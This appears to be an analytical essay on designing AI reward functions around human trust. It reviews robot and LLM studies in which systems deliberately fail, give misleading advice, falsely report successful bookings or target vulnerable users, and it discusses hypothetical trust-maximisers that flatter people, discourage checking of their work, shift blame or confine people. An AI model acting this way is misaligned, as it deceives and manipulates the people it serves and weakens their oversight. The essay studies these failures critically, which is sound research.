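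Experiments have also found that failures affect trust more than successes do. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) allows for this by giving successes and failures separate weights. If a success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 3 to *b*, the one failure in the table cancels the three successes, leaving both counts at 4 and expected trust at 0.5.

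Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) tested a trust model with human participants in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* and reported that it accurately captured moment-to-moment changes in trust. They sorted participants by how their trust changed into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others, and expected less of the robot. A robot that used the same weights for everyone would probably misjudge some people.

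The basic model also cannot count a success or a failure until a task is over. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, updated the trust estimate during the task. Their robot arm had to carry a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. A person first guided the arm by hand, and the software learned a reward function from these demonstrations. The function scored each step from −1 to 1, and a step counted as a success if its score was above a threshold. This reward measures the robot's performance, and the model predicts trust from it, so the robot is not rewarded for being trusted.

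In five test runs, the estimates at the end of the task missed the person's reported trust by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for a model that counted only whole tasks. However, the simpler model did better in two of the five runs, and the only participant was a 25-year-old man with experience with robots. He reported his trust only at the end of each run, so there were no reports to check the estimates during the task against.

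The weights that best fitted his answers were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure. Dagdanov and colleagues saw this as agreeing with earlier evidence that failures count for more than successes. This is weak support because their formula multiplies the success weight by a number no larger than 1 and the failure weight by a number no smaller than 1, so failures would count for at least as much even if the weights were equal.

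### A robot that plans around trust

A robot cannot observe trust directly, but it can infer trust from what people do. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Min Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that does this and plans accordingly. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the present state and the agents' actions. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, so the robot assigns a probability to each possible value of that part and revises these probabilities as it learns more. In the trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

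The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object herself for a score of 0. She therefore faced a bet of the kind Coleman describes with each object.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | Any above 0 |
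| Fish can | 2 | −4 | Above 0.67 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | Above 0.75 |

People don't follow such a rule exactly, so Chen and colleagues assumed that a person becomes more likely to let the robot continue as the bet gets better. In their model, someone who thinks the robot has a 0.75 chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue half the time. At 0.9 she lets it continue about 86 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about 5 per cent. Her estimate of the robot's chances depends on how much she trusts it.

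The researchers fitted the model to the answers of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. The model matched their choices slightly better than one that ignored trust, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which usually improves the fit. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with a larger drop if trust had been high.

They then compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust, using 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. The robot never failed in these trials. The version that ignored trust went for the wine glass first because it was worth the most, and many people stopped it. The trust-POMDP version started with the bottles, where people had nothing to lose by letting it try, and left the glass until last. In the laboratory, people stepped in to save the glass 71 per cent less often with the trust-POMDP version, and they never stepped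 in for the can. Teams with this version scored significantly higher in both experiments.

But average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the robot that started with the glass gained a lot of trust from the people who let it continue. The trust-POMDP robot scored better because it attempted the risky objects after people had seen it succeed.

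The researchers also ran simulations in which the robot was 90 per cent likely to drop the glass, so the person was better off moving it herself. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and lowered the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The robot now began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If she let it continue, it inferred that her trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. If she stopped it, her trust was already low enough that it did not need to fail on purpose.

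A robot that maximised trust instead went for the glass first. The person was most likely to step in at the start, before her trust had grown, and if she didn't, the robot had less trust to lose by failing. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the team's score. Maximising trust can therefore lower a team's score, though the gap here was modest.

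The robot that failed on purpose misled the person about its skill with bottles so that she would be rightly cautious about the glass. It had no better option because it could not speak and its model had only one level of trust for all objects. If trust concerns a particular action, as Melvin Chen argues, she could have trusted the robot with bottles but not with glasses. Min Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with several dimensions of trust might be more accurate.

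### When misleading advice pays

A robot that only gives advice may benefit from being distrusted. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot whose human partner tends to do the opposite of what it recommends when she doesn't trust it. The robot learned to lower her trust on purpose and exploit this tendency. Guo, Shi and Yang proposed adding a trust-seeking term to the reward function to prevent this.

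In the later paper by Guo and colleagues, a person and a robot search a series of buildings on a search-and-rescue mission. The robot scans each building and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear, which is safer but slower. Both get the same reward, based on injuries and lost time. In a building with a threat, the penalty is 61 if she wears the gear and 110 if she doesn't. Without a threat, it is 50 with the gear and 6 without it.

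Suppose the robot estimates a 6 per cent chance of a threat. The average loss is 0.06 × 110 + 0.94 × 6 ≈ 12 if she goes in without the gear and about 51 if she wears it, so she should leave it behind. If her trust is 0.2, she follows the robot's advice 20 per cent of the time and does the opposite 80 per cent of the time. The average loss is then 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 51 ≈ 43 if the robot advises her honestly, but only about 20 if it tells her to wear the gear. The robot therefore does better by giving the wrong advice, because she usually does the opposite. She will probably find no threat and trust the robot even less, which makes this tactic more reliable in the next building.

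The example depends on an odd assumption about people. Someone who distrusts a robot may well ignore it and use her own judgement, and the robot could not then exploit her in this way. But the simulation shows that sharing a goal with a person does not guarantee that a robot will be honest.

### Adding trust to the reward

Guo and colleagues describe earlier findings that a robot often loses people's trust when it maximises its task reward, but performs worse at the task when it maximises trust. They wanted a trust reward that would lower task performance by no more than a limit set in advance.

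They treat the mission as a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. In each round, the robot sees the current state, which consists of the two counts in the Beta model, and gives its advice. The person sees the advice and acts. Their actions determine the next state and both players' rewards. The researchers assume that the person responds to a given state and piece of advice with the same probabilities every time, so the robot can treat the person as part of its environment.

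The robot's extra reward comes from reward shaping, which means adding a term to a reward function to guide learning. The designers choose a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Here it is higher when the person has had more good experiences with the robot. When the state changes from s to s′, the robot receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Most of these bonuses cancel out when they are added up. Over two rounds, the discounted total is

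[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁)

The middle state, s₂, cancels out. In a mission of N rounds, every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way. The robot can't change the first state, so the bonuses amount to a single bonus for the potential at the end. The robot will never give up more task reward than it can gain from that bonus, so the designers can limit the loss by limiting how much the bonus can vary. If they are willing to lose at most ε (epsilon) points of task reward, they can make each correct recommendation worth ε / N.

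In a mission of ten buildings, an ε of 30 makes each correct recommendation worth 3 points. In the example above, honest advice is right 94 per cent of the time and misleading advice 6 per cent, so honesty earns an extra 0.88 × 3 ≈ 2.6 points, far less than the 23 points that misleading the person saves. With an ε of 300, honesty earns about 26 extra points, which makes it the better choice if we ignore the effects on later buildings. Likewise, in the simulations, the robot with no bonus misled people whose trust was below about half. It gave honest advice more often as the bonus grew, and did so in most states at an ε of 300. The loss of task reward always stayed within ε.

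This method rewards only the robot's record at the end of the mission. An AI meant to maximise total trust over time would need a different kind of reward. The method also depends on the mission ending. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this kind don't change the best policy in a task with no end.

Designers also have to set ε before they know how much reward the robot must give up to be honest. If they choose 30, the robot may still mislead the people who trust it least. Guo and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and note that designers could use it to steer trust towards a chosen level instead of increasing it.

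### More trust without better results

In these simulations, the robot gains trust by being right. Experiments with people suggest that a robot can also gain trust in ways that barely improve performance on the task. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students searched 40 sites in each of three simulated missions, while an adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. In one mission, the adviser learned how much the student cared about safety compared with speed and adopted those priorities. In the other two, it kept its own.

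The students' average trust in the adviser that adopted their priorities was 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the others. They followed its recommendation at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. They also thought they had performed better with it, but their performance did not differ significantly between advisers, even though the researchers scored it by each student's own priorities.

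Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same way in every mission. If so, the adaptive adviser won their trust mainly by recommending what they were going to do anyway. The students found the missions less frustrating with this adviser, but it may be of little help to someone whose own judgement is poor.

A pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), had a similar result with a social robot. One version of the robot adapted its dialogue and offered help unprompted, while the other only responded when asked. As long as communication worked well enough, people trusted the first version significantly more, but their accuracy on the task did not reliably differ. This result is hard to explain with a model that counts only successes and failures, because such a model doesn't represent the robot's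 manner.

### Recent robot planners

Recent projects differ on whether to include trust in the reward. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) describes a simulated organisation that uses reinforcement learning to allocate services to a community. The system accounts for people's trust when it plans, but its reward function excludes trust because trust has no value to the organisation in itself. This version did better on fairness and average trust than one that ignored trust, at least in some conditions where people were initially fairly trusting. But in some simulations, the system maximised its reward by giving everyone services of little or no quality, even though it accounted for their trust.

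Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, include trust in what the robot optimises. They studied self-driving cars that merge into the same traffic again and again. If a car is always cautious, drivers learn that it will give way and stop letting it in. Earlier planners kept drivers on their toes by making the car unpredictable, which cost it their trust. The new planner minimises

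β × (influence cost) + (1 − β) × (trust cost)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The influence cost is high when drivers think they can exploit the car, and the trust cost is high when the car behaves erratically. The planner also has to meet a fixed standard on the merging task itself. In tests that included a user study, it performed about as well as the unpredictable planners, and people trusted it significantly more.

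The trust cost measures how predictable the car is, and the researchers checked separately whether people trusted it. A term based on predictability is harder to game than one based on people's attitudes, but predictability is only one reason for trust. The formula also doesn't determine β, so designers still have to decide how much weight to give trust.

Other researchers are trying to help robots estimate trust in real time. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), people working with a robot on a chemical task compared pairs of robot movements, which differed in features such as speed or distance, and said which they preferred. A machine-learning model then learned to predict these preferences from people's body language. A robot could use the predictions to adjust its movements without asking anyone. But body language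 can be a misleading sign of trust, since a person may lean away from an arm that is too close to her face and still trust the robot to handle the chemicals.

### Esteem as a reward

Melvin Chen proposes a more ambitious use of trust, which he calls trust-engineering. He doubts that designers can give an AI virtues such as loyalty and prudence, so he aims for "trust-responsiveness" instead. A person is trust-responsive if being counted on gives her a reason to be reliable. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1995 that trust can give even people with no special virtue such a reason, because they want others to think well of them. For example, an employee who is given the keys to the shop may lock up carefully to keep his manager's good opinion.

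Melvin Chen proposes building this desire for esteem into the reward function. His example is an AI that scores people's creditworthiness. Lenders who use the scores and reliable third parties, such as economists and government agencies, would rate the system much as people rate hotels. The system's reward would combine these ratings, perhaps with more weight for raters whom others esteem highly. Alternatively, the system could infer a reward function from the behaviour of a trustworthy human credit scorer.

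He rejects the easier route of giving machines faces that people instinctively trust, such as smiling or babyish ones. Such faces would win trust without making the machine more trustworthy. He expects esteem to work better because keeping people's good opinion usually requires treating them well.

The credit example shows how much this depends on who gives the ratings. Melvin Chen does not list borrowers among the raters. If the system rejects an applicant who would have repaid her loan, the lender never finds out, so its rating of the system may not fall. Lenders might prefer a system that is too strict, because they notice defaults more easily than missed customers. The rejected applicant has the best reason to complain, but she does not rate the system. Including borrowers would help, although they might rate the system highly just because it approved their loans.

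The proposal also doesn't clearly produce trust-responsiveness. Chen thinks this requires being aware that someone is counting on you, but ratings only record what people thought of the system's past work. The shop employee is careful because he knows his manager is relying on him tonight. A credit scorer that learns from ratings could behave the same way whether a lender was about to stake a million euros on its answer or was only testing it. To be trust-responsive, it would also need an estimate of how much people are relying on it, which is closer to what the trust-POMDP provides.

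Chen argues in a footnote that reward hacking is a general problem in AI, so it is no reason to dismiss his idea. This is fair, but the problem may be worse here than for most rewards, because a system that earns its reward from people's opinions may be able to change those opinions directly. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Chen presents it as a starting point.

### What the robot models assume

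The robot models work because their tasks are narrow, with five objects on a table or a series of buildings to search, and trust is a single number for one kind of job. In *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues tried to define a more general trust function. They list what it should depend on, including what the person observes, what the AI does and the resulting reward, but don't specify how to combine these. They think any specific measure would have to suit a particular domain.

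The Beta model also needs someone to decide what counts as a success. This is easy when the wine glass is either on the tray or broken on the floor. It is harder when a chatbot advises someone to leave her job, since she may not know for years, if ever, whether the advice was good.

The models also assume that the robot has little power over what people think. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them and that trust depends mainly on how capable it seems. The search-and-rescue robot can only recommend gear or no gear, and it gains trust only when its advice proves right. It cannot flatter the person or hide a mistake. Even so, the simulated robot sometimes benefited from misleading the person.

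## What a trust-based reward function must specify

Unlike these robots, a trust-maximizer would deal with millions of people who want different things from it, and its designers would need a rule that turns all their trust into one reward. One way to write the goal is that the AI should choose its behaviour to maximise

E [ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ ( αCᵢⱼₜ + (1 − α)Aᵢⱼₜ ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
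| E | The average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability |
| Σₜ | The sum over periods t, such as years, starting with t = 0 |
| γᵗ | The discount factor, multiplied by itself t times |
| Σᵢ | The sum over the people i who count in that period |
| wᵢ | How much person i's trust counts |
| Σⱼ | The sum over the jobs j that people might trust the AI to do |
| vⱼ | How much trust in job j counts |
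| Cᵢⱼₜ | Person i's cognitive trust in the AI to do job j in period t, from 0 to 1 |
| Aᵢⱼₜ | The same person's affective trust, also from 0 to 1 |
| α | The weight of cognitive trust, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose only one person and one job count, each with a weight of 1, and α is 0.5. If her cognitive trust is 0.8 and her affective trust is 0.4, she contributes 0.6 this year. If nothing changes and γ is 0.9, she contributes another 0.54 next year.

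The formula is less precise than it looks because every symbol in it stands for a decision that somebody has to make. Somebody must also decide what counts as the AI and what it may do to raise the scores, and the formula has no symbols for these decisions.

### Whose trust, and how to add it up

Suppose ten people count equally and the AI can follow one of two policies. Policy A leaves eight people with trust of 0.9 and two with 0.1, while policy B leaves all ten with 0.7. If the designers add up everyone's trust, A scores higher, by 7.4 to 7.0. If they use only the trust of the least trusting person, B scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.1. The two people who distrust the AI under A might belong to a minority that it serves badly, but in the sum their distrust is outweighed by the higher trust of the other eight.

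A commenter on Kirchner and von Wendt's post similarly worried that a trust-maximizer might split humanity into camps, with some people devoted to it and others convinced that it was hostile. Von Wendt replied that this would go against the goal of maximizing trust among all humans, and that an honest trust-maximizer would have to find ways to benefit even groups with conflicting interests. But if the reward is the sum of everyone's trust, it can increase without benefiting both camps, as long as the gains in one outweigh the losses in the other.

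If the score is the lowest trust level in the group, one person who will never trust any machine would fix it at his own level, and the AI would gain nothing by treating everyone else well. A compromise is to add up the square roots of people's trust, so that extra trust counts for less the more a person already has. Policy A then scores about 8.2 and policy B about 8.4. But the designers have to choose how quickly the value of extra trust declines, and a slower decline would put A ahead again.

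A reward function that combines people's preferences uses some rule to do so, even if its designers never state it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, already combines differing preferences through an implicit voting rule.

The designers also have to decide whose trust to count. They might prefer the average to the sum, so that the size of the population makes no difference. Under policy A the average is 0.74, but it rises to 0.9 if the two people who distrust the AI are no longer counted, so the AI can increase its reward by driving its critics away. If the reward were the sum, losing those two people would reduce it by 0.2. Kirchner and von Wendt wanted to count only clear-minded adults who can make rational, informed decisions.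 This is sensible, but an AI that advises doctors might then raise the average by persuading the doctors that its critics are confused.

Another commenter assumed that trust works like customer reviews, so an AI could build up a good rating and then kill everyone at once, which would freeze the rating for ever. The reply was that total trust over time stops growing when nobody is left to trust, so an AI rewarded for that total would have a reason to keep people alive and even to maximise their number. The commenter also pointed out that average trust among zero people is zero divided by zero, so the result depends on how the programmer handled that case, and a value of 1 would give an empty planet a perfect score.

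The sum avoids this problem but rewards having more people. Twenty people with trust of 0.4 add up to 8.0, more than the 7.0 from ten people with trust of 0.7. If the sum also counted the dead, the AI might get more reward from high birth and death rates than from a stable population. The designers could instead fix the list of people at the start and assign a score of 0 to anyone who dies or leaves. The AI would then gain nothing by removing critics or adding new people, but it would have no reason to earn the trust of anyone born later.

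### Trust in what

Kirchner and von Wendt noticed that the word "it" in their goal was unclear. An AGI might be a network of loosely connected systems with separate reward functions, and it might make copies of itself. If trust in each copy counts separately, a thousand copies that a person trusts at 0.5 add up to 500, so the AI gains more reward by copying itself than by improving. If only the original counts, the AI can leave actions that would damage trust to copies that people don't connect with it. Subsystems with separate rewards can gain by shifting blame to each other. For example, a scheduling program that loses a patient's appointment protects its score if it convinces her that the messaging program was at fault.

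One proposal is to attach the trust to a brand, since companies use brands to create trust and customers will pay more for the same product if it carries a trusted brand. The AI would then have a strong reason to control where its brand appeared, and could license it to other AIs that met its standards of honesty. But the AI could exploit this scheme by buying products that people already trust and putting its brand on them. After a scandal, it could also quietly remove its brand from the product that failed.

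Defining "it" as everything the AI controls would close these loopholes, but people can only trust something under a name or description they recognise. Someone who rates their banking assistant may not know that the same AI writes the news summaries they read, so their rating covers only the part of the AI they know about.

### Trust to do what

If trust concerns a particular action, as Melvin Chen argues, the designers have to decide which actions count and how much each one counts. Suppose a man asks an AI 99 harmless questions a year, such as how long to boil an egg, and one question about chest pain. His trust is 0.95 for the harmless questions and 0.2 for the chest pain question. His average trust is about 0.94 if every question counts equally, but about 0.57 if the chest pain question counts a hundred times as much as each of the others.

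If the reward averages trust across jobs and weights each job by its frequency, it rewards the AI for winning trust where it is easy to win and for steering people towards subjects where it rarely goes wrong. Weighting by stakes instead makes the AI seek trust where its mistakes would do the most harm, even for jobs it does badly. The designers could count only the jobs people give it, but then it can raise its average by refusing the hard ones.

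The stakes also vary within a single job. Someone may follow an AI's advice on investing €100 but ignore the same advice on investing her pension. Respondents asked whether they trust AI "with investments" must each imagine a sum. Asking for the largest sum they would risk is more precise, but rich people would then look more trusting than poor people with the same opinion of the AI.

### On what scale

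Suppose two people rate their trust in an AI on a five-point scale, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "completely". Under one policy they answer 2 and 5, and under another they both answer 3. If the five options score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first policy has the higher total, 7 to 6. If they score 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6.5, the second policy has the higher total, 10 to 9.5. Both scorings keep the options in the same order, and the answers don't show which scoring is right.

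The answers form an ordinal scale, so a 5 means more trust than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Researchers who average survey answers usually treat the steps as equal. This may do little harm if they only want to know whether one group tends to trust more than another, but an optimiser can exploit it. If an AI can move someone from 4 to 5 more easily than from 1 to 2, and both moves earn one point, it will focus on people who already trust it.

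The zero point also matters if the reward sums people's scores and the number of people can change. If a survey's five options score 1 to 5, ten people who choose the second option total 20, and six who choose the third total 18. If the options score 0 to 4, the same answers total 10 and 12, so the group of six has the higher total. If distrust scores below zero, each person who distrusts the AI lowers the total, so the AI's reward rises whenever one of them drops out.

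Even if the spacing were agreed, different people's answers might not be comparable. One person may answer 3 and mean the same as another who answers 5. Psychologists look for this problem between groups by testing for measurement invariance. A questionnaire has this property if people with the same underlying trust tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually check first whether the items form the same factors in both groups, then whether each item is equally closely related to its factor, and finally whether people at the same level of the factor give the same average answer to each item. This last condition has to hold before anyone can compare the groups' average scores. If it doesn't, an AI may seem more trusted in one country only because people there choose higher numbers.

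The same problem arises over time, and here the AI may cause it. Some taxi-app drivers tell passengers that anything below five stars counts as a failure. An AI could likewise teach its users that 5 means "no serious complaints", which would raise its score without making anyone trust it more.

### Which kinds, with what weights

The reward weights cognitive trust by α and affective trust by 1 − α, and an optimiser may respond by working on only one of them. Suppose one unit of effort can raise a person's cognitive trust by 0.1 or their affective trust by 0.3. The reward then rises by 0.1α or 0.3(1 − α), and the second is larger whenever α is below 0.75. Setting α at 0.7 gives cognitive trust more than twice the weight of affective trust. But a unit of effort still adds only 0.07 to the reward if the AI becomes more competent, compared with 0.09 if it becomes more endearing, so the AI puts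 all its effort into affective trust.

The high correlation between the two kinds of trust in surveys may not prevent this, because raising one won't necessarily raise the other. The people surveyed had dealt with colleagues or chatbots that behaved in ordinary ways, and an AI that maximises one kind of trust may behave in ways that none of them had met. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this point. It defines a good proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under a "base policy", such as normal human driving. Average speed on a road is a good proxy for short commutes, yet a system trained to maximise speed can leave commuters worse off than ordinary drivers do.

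Even with a very high α, the AI could earn reward through flattery instead of competence, because flattery can raise the cognitive score too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that people had more moral trust in a sycophantic model, one that told them what they wanted to hear, and more confidence in its capability and reliability.

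The designers could multiply the cognitive and affective trust scores instead of adding them. If both scores start at zero and the AI has four units of effort, it does best by putting two units into each, which gives a cognitive score of 0.2 and an affective score of 0.6. If the designers reward only the lower score, the AI puts three units into cognitive trust and one into affective trust, and both scores reach 0.3. Either rule stops the AI from neglecting one kind of trust. But some jobs need only one kind, such as spreadsheet work, where few people want affection from the software.

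### Which signals

Cognitive and affective trust are states of mind, so in practice designers would reward the AI for signals of trust. Rewarding a signal gives the AI an incentive to produce it by any means that works.

Using a survey as a reward can encourage a model to pressure the people who answer it. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a very short survey. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when it becomes the reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling.

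In another setting, simulated users told the model about problems such as drug use. Some rated it higher when it encouraged their harmful behaviour, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the model. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. Because the researchers designed these users to be exploitable, the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but doesn't measure how many real people would give them. The researchers think it plausible that a small minority would.

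Rewarding an AI for how much people use it can encourage them to depend on it. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, 12 participants were concerned about sycophancy. One of them thought that maximising use often conflicts with a person's well-being, and described a loop in which isolated people use the system more and become more isolated as a result. If an AI were rewarded for the number of conversations, this loop would increase its reward.

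If an AI is rewarded for compliance, meaning how often people follow its advice, it can increase the reward without becoming more trusted. It can recommend what people were already going to do, or make its advice tiresome to refuse. For example, if a program that plans a hospital's shifts required a written justification each time a manager overruled it, managers would soon overrule it less often.

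Rewarding an AI when people don't check its work is the most troubling case, because checking is how they find its mistakes. Suppose an employee thinks that 5 per cent of an AI's summaries contain an error, and that each error she misses costs her €100. An unchecked summary then costs her €5 on average. Checking one takes €2 of her time and catches every error, so she checks them all. The AI can stop her from checking by getting its error rate below 2 per cent and showing her that it has. It can also make checking slower, by leaving out page references, until each check costs her more than €5. The AI gets the same reward either way, but in the second case she loses an average of €5 per summary instead of spending €2. She also stops finding errors, so her trust is less likely to fall.

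Kirchner and von Wendt suggested combining several signals to make reward hacking harder. This should help against tricks that affect only one signal. Suppose that survey answers, amount of use, compliance with the AI's suggestions and the share of its work left unchecked all score 0.5, and the AI bribes users to give survey answers that score 0.9. The average rises only to 0.6, and if the reward depends on the lowest signal, it doesn't rise at all. But a user who has become dependent on the AI will praise it, use it constantly, do what it suggests and rarely check its work. If this raises all four signals to 0.9, the average and the lowest signal also rise to 0.9, so combining them doesn't help.

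Adding a reward signal can also weaken existing ones that work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this appears to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model first had liked it. Only some expert testers had noticed that its behaviour felt slightly off.

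The testers' impressions were not part of the reward, which may be why they were informative. Designers could keep some signals out of the reward and use them only to test the AI, but the tests have to be able to detect the relevant harm. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the model being trained learned subtler manipulation.

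### Over what time

The discount factor γ affects both whether lying increases the AI's total reward and how much the trust of people alive today counts relative to that of people not yet born. In Kirchner and von Wendt's example, an AI trying to prevent self-destructive wars might imprison everyone until it found a way to colonise other planets. The prisoners would hardly trust it, but later generations might think it far-sighted and even be grateful.

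Suppose people's trust adds up to 5 units a year if the AI leaves them free. If it confines them, it gets nothing for fifty years and then 10 units a year forever. With a yearly discount factor γ, confinement gives the higher total when 2γ⁵⁰ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.986. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore confine everyone, while one with 0.98 would not. If the colonies multiplied trust by ten instead of two, the threshold would fall to about 0.955, and the second AI would confine everyone too. The designers therefore can't pick a safe discount factor without knowing how much trust the AI could gain in the long term.

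Population growth makes this harder. If γ is 0.99 and the population grows by 2 per cent a year, each year's total counts about 1 per cent more than the last, because 0.99 × 1.02 is just under 1.01. The sum then has no upper limit, and the distant future outweighs anything that happens now.

A more direct safeguard would be a rule that living people's trust must never fall below some level. This would rule out mass imprisonment, but it might also stop the AI from telling people unwelcome truths, such as that a popular medicine doesn't work.

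### By what means

Kirchner and von Wendt wanted to exclude trust produced by drugs or psychological pressure, and they counted any such influence as deception. Von Wendt later added force, amnesia and hypnosis to the list. But a trust score of 0.8 could result from either good advice or a sedative, so designers can't apply the exclusion from the score alone. They also need a causal model of influence, which traces how the AI's actions affect people and how those effects lead to trust.

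One tool for this is the causal influence diagram, which shows an agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant facts as points, with arrows for what influences what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used these diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent may have a reason to control. An agent can have a reason to control something that lies on a chain of arrows from its action to its reward. If frightened users give higher trust ratings, a chain runs from the AI's behaviour through their fear to its reward, so it may have a reason to frighten them.

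*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed training agents to ignore some of these chains. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as political beliefs may be. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent took it. The agent then chooses the action that would earn the most reward if the delicate part developed that way whatever the agent did, so changing that part earns the agent nothing.

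They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him to get the 10 points. If the designers treat his position as delicate, the agent evaluates the short route as if he were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route.

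For trust, the delicate part might be a user's mood. Suppose honest help raises her trust by 0.2, all because the help was useful, while flattery raises it by 0.4, with 0.1 from useful content and 0.3 from the pleasant feeling. A system that simply maximizes trust would flatter her. With a path-specific objective that holds her mood at its default, honest help still scores 0.2 but flattery scores only 0.1, so the system would help her honestly.

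Farquhar and colleagues also tested a similar case by simulating systems that recommend articles. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but their loyalty as something the system could fairly win through good service. Compared with ordinary training, the new objective slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

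The method therefore removes the incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't prevent harm as a side effect. It is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that it can withstand unintended influence. Lonely people's attachments may not be stable in this sense. A chatbot with no incentive to make people dependent could still do so by being kind and available at any hour.

It also requires a causal diagram of the user's mind, which nobody has. Beliefs and feelings are hard to observe, and experiments alone can't establish most path-specific effects beyond a single time step, although simulations with further assumptions can. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

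Trust raises another problem because it is hard to define and easy to manipulate. If the designers treat it as delicate, the AI has no reason to earn it. To give the AI a reason, they would have to leave open the path from good service to trust and close the paths through fear, mood or dependence. But an honest explanation and a skilful lie both work by changing what a person believes. Closing the path through beliefs would leave the AI with no reward for honesty, but if the path stays open, the AI can get as much reward for lying as for telling the truth. To distinguish honest explanations from lies, the diagram would have to represent whether the person's beliefs are true.

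### When the AI changes people's standards

An AI can also win trust by changing what people expect of it. Suppose a woman at first trusts only answers that cite sources. After a year with a smooth and confident assistant, she no longer asks for them. Her trust has risen, but the assistant deserves it only by her new standards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem for preferences in general. It extends the Markov decision process so that the AI's actions can change how the person evaluates outcomes. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first conspiracy video, which loses the AI 100 points, but he enjoys the later ones, which earn it 100 points each. If the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, and plans for more than two steps, its best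 policy is always to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either can encourage undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their results apply fairly directly to trust. If the reward uses a person's current standards at each moment, the AI can earn more reward by lowering them. If it uses her final standards, the AI has even more freedom to change them, because her original objections never count. The grateful descendants of the imprisoned population are an extreme example.

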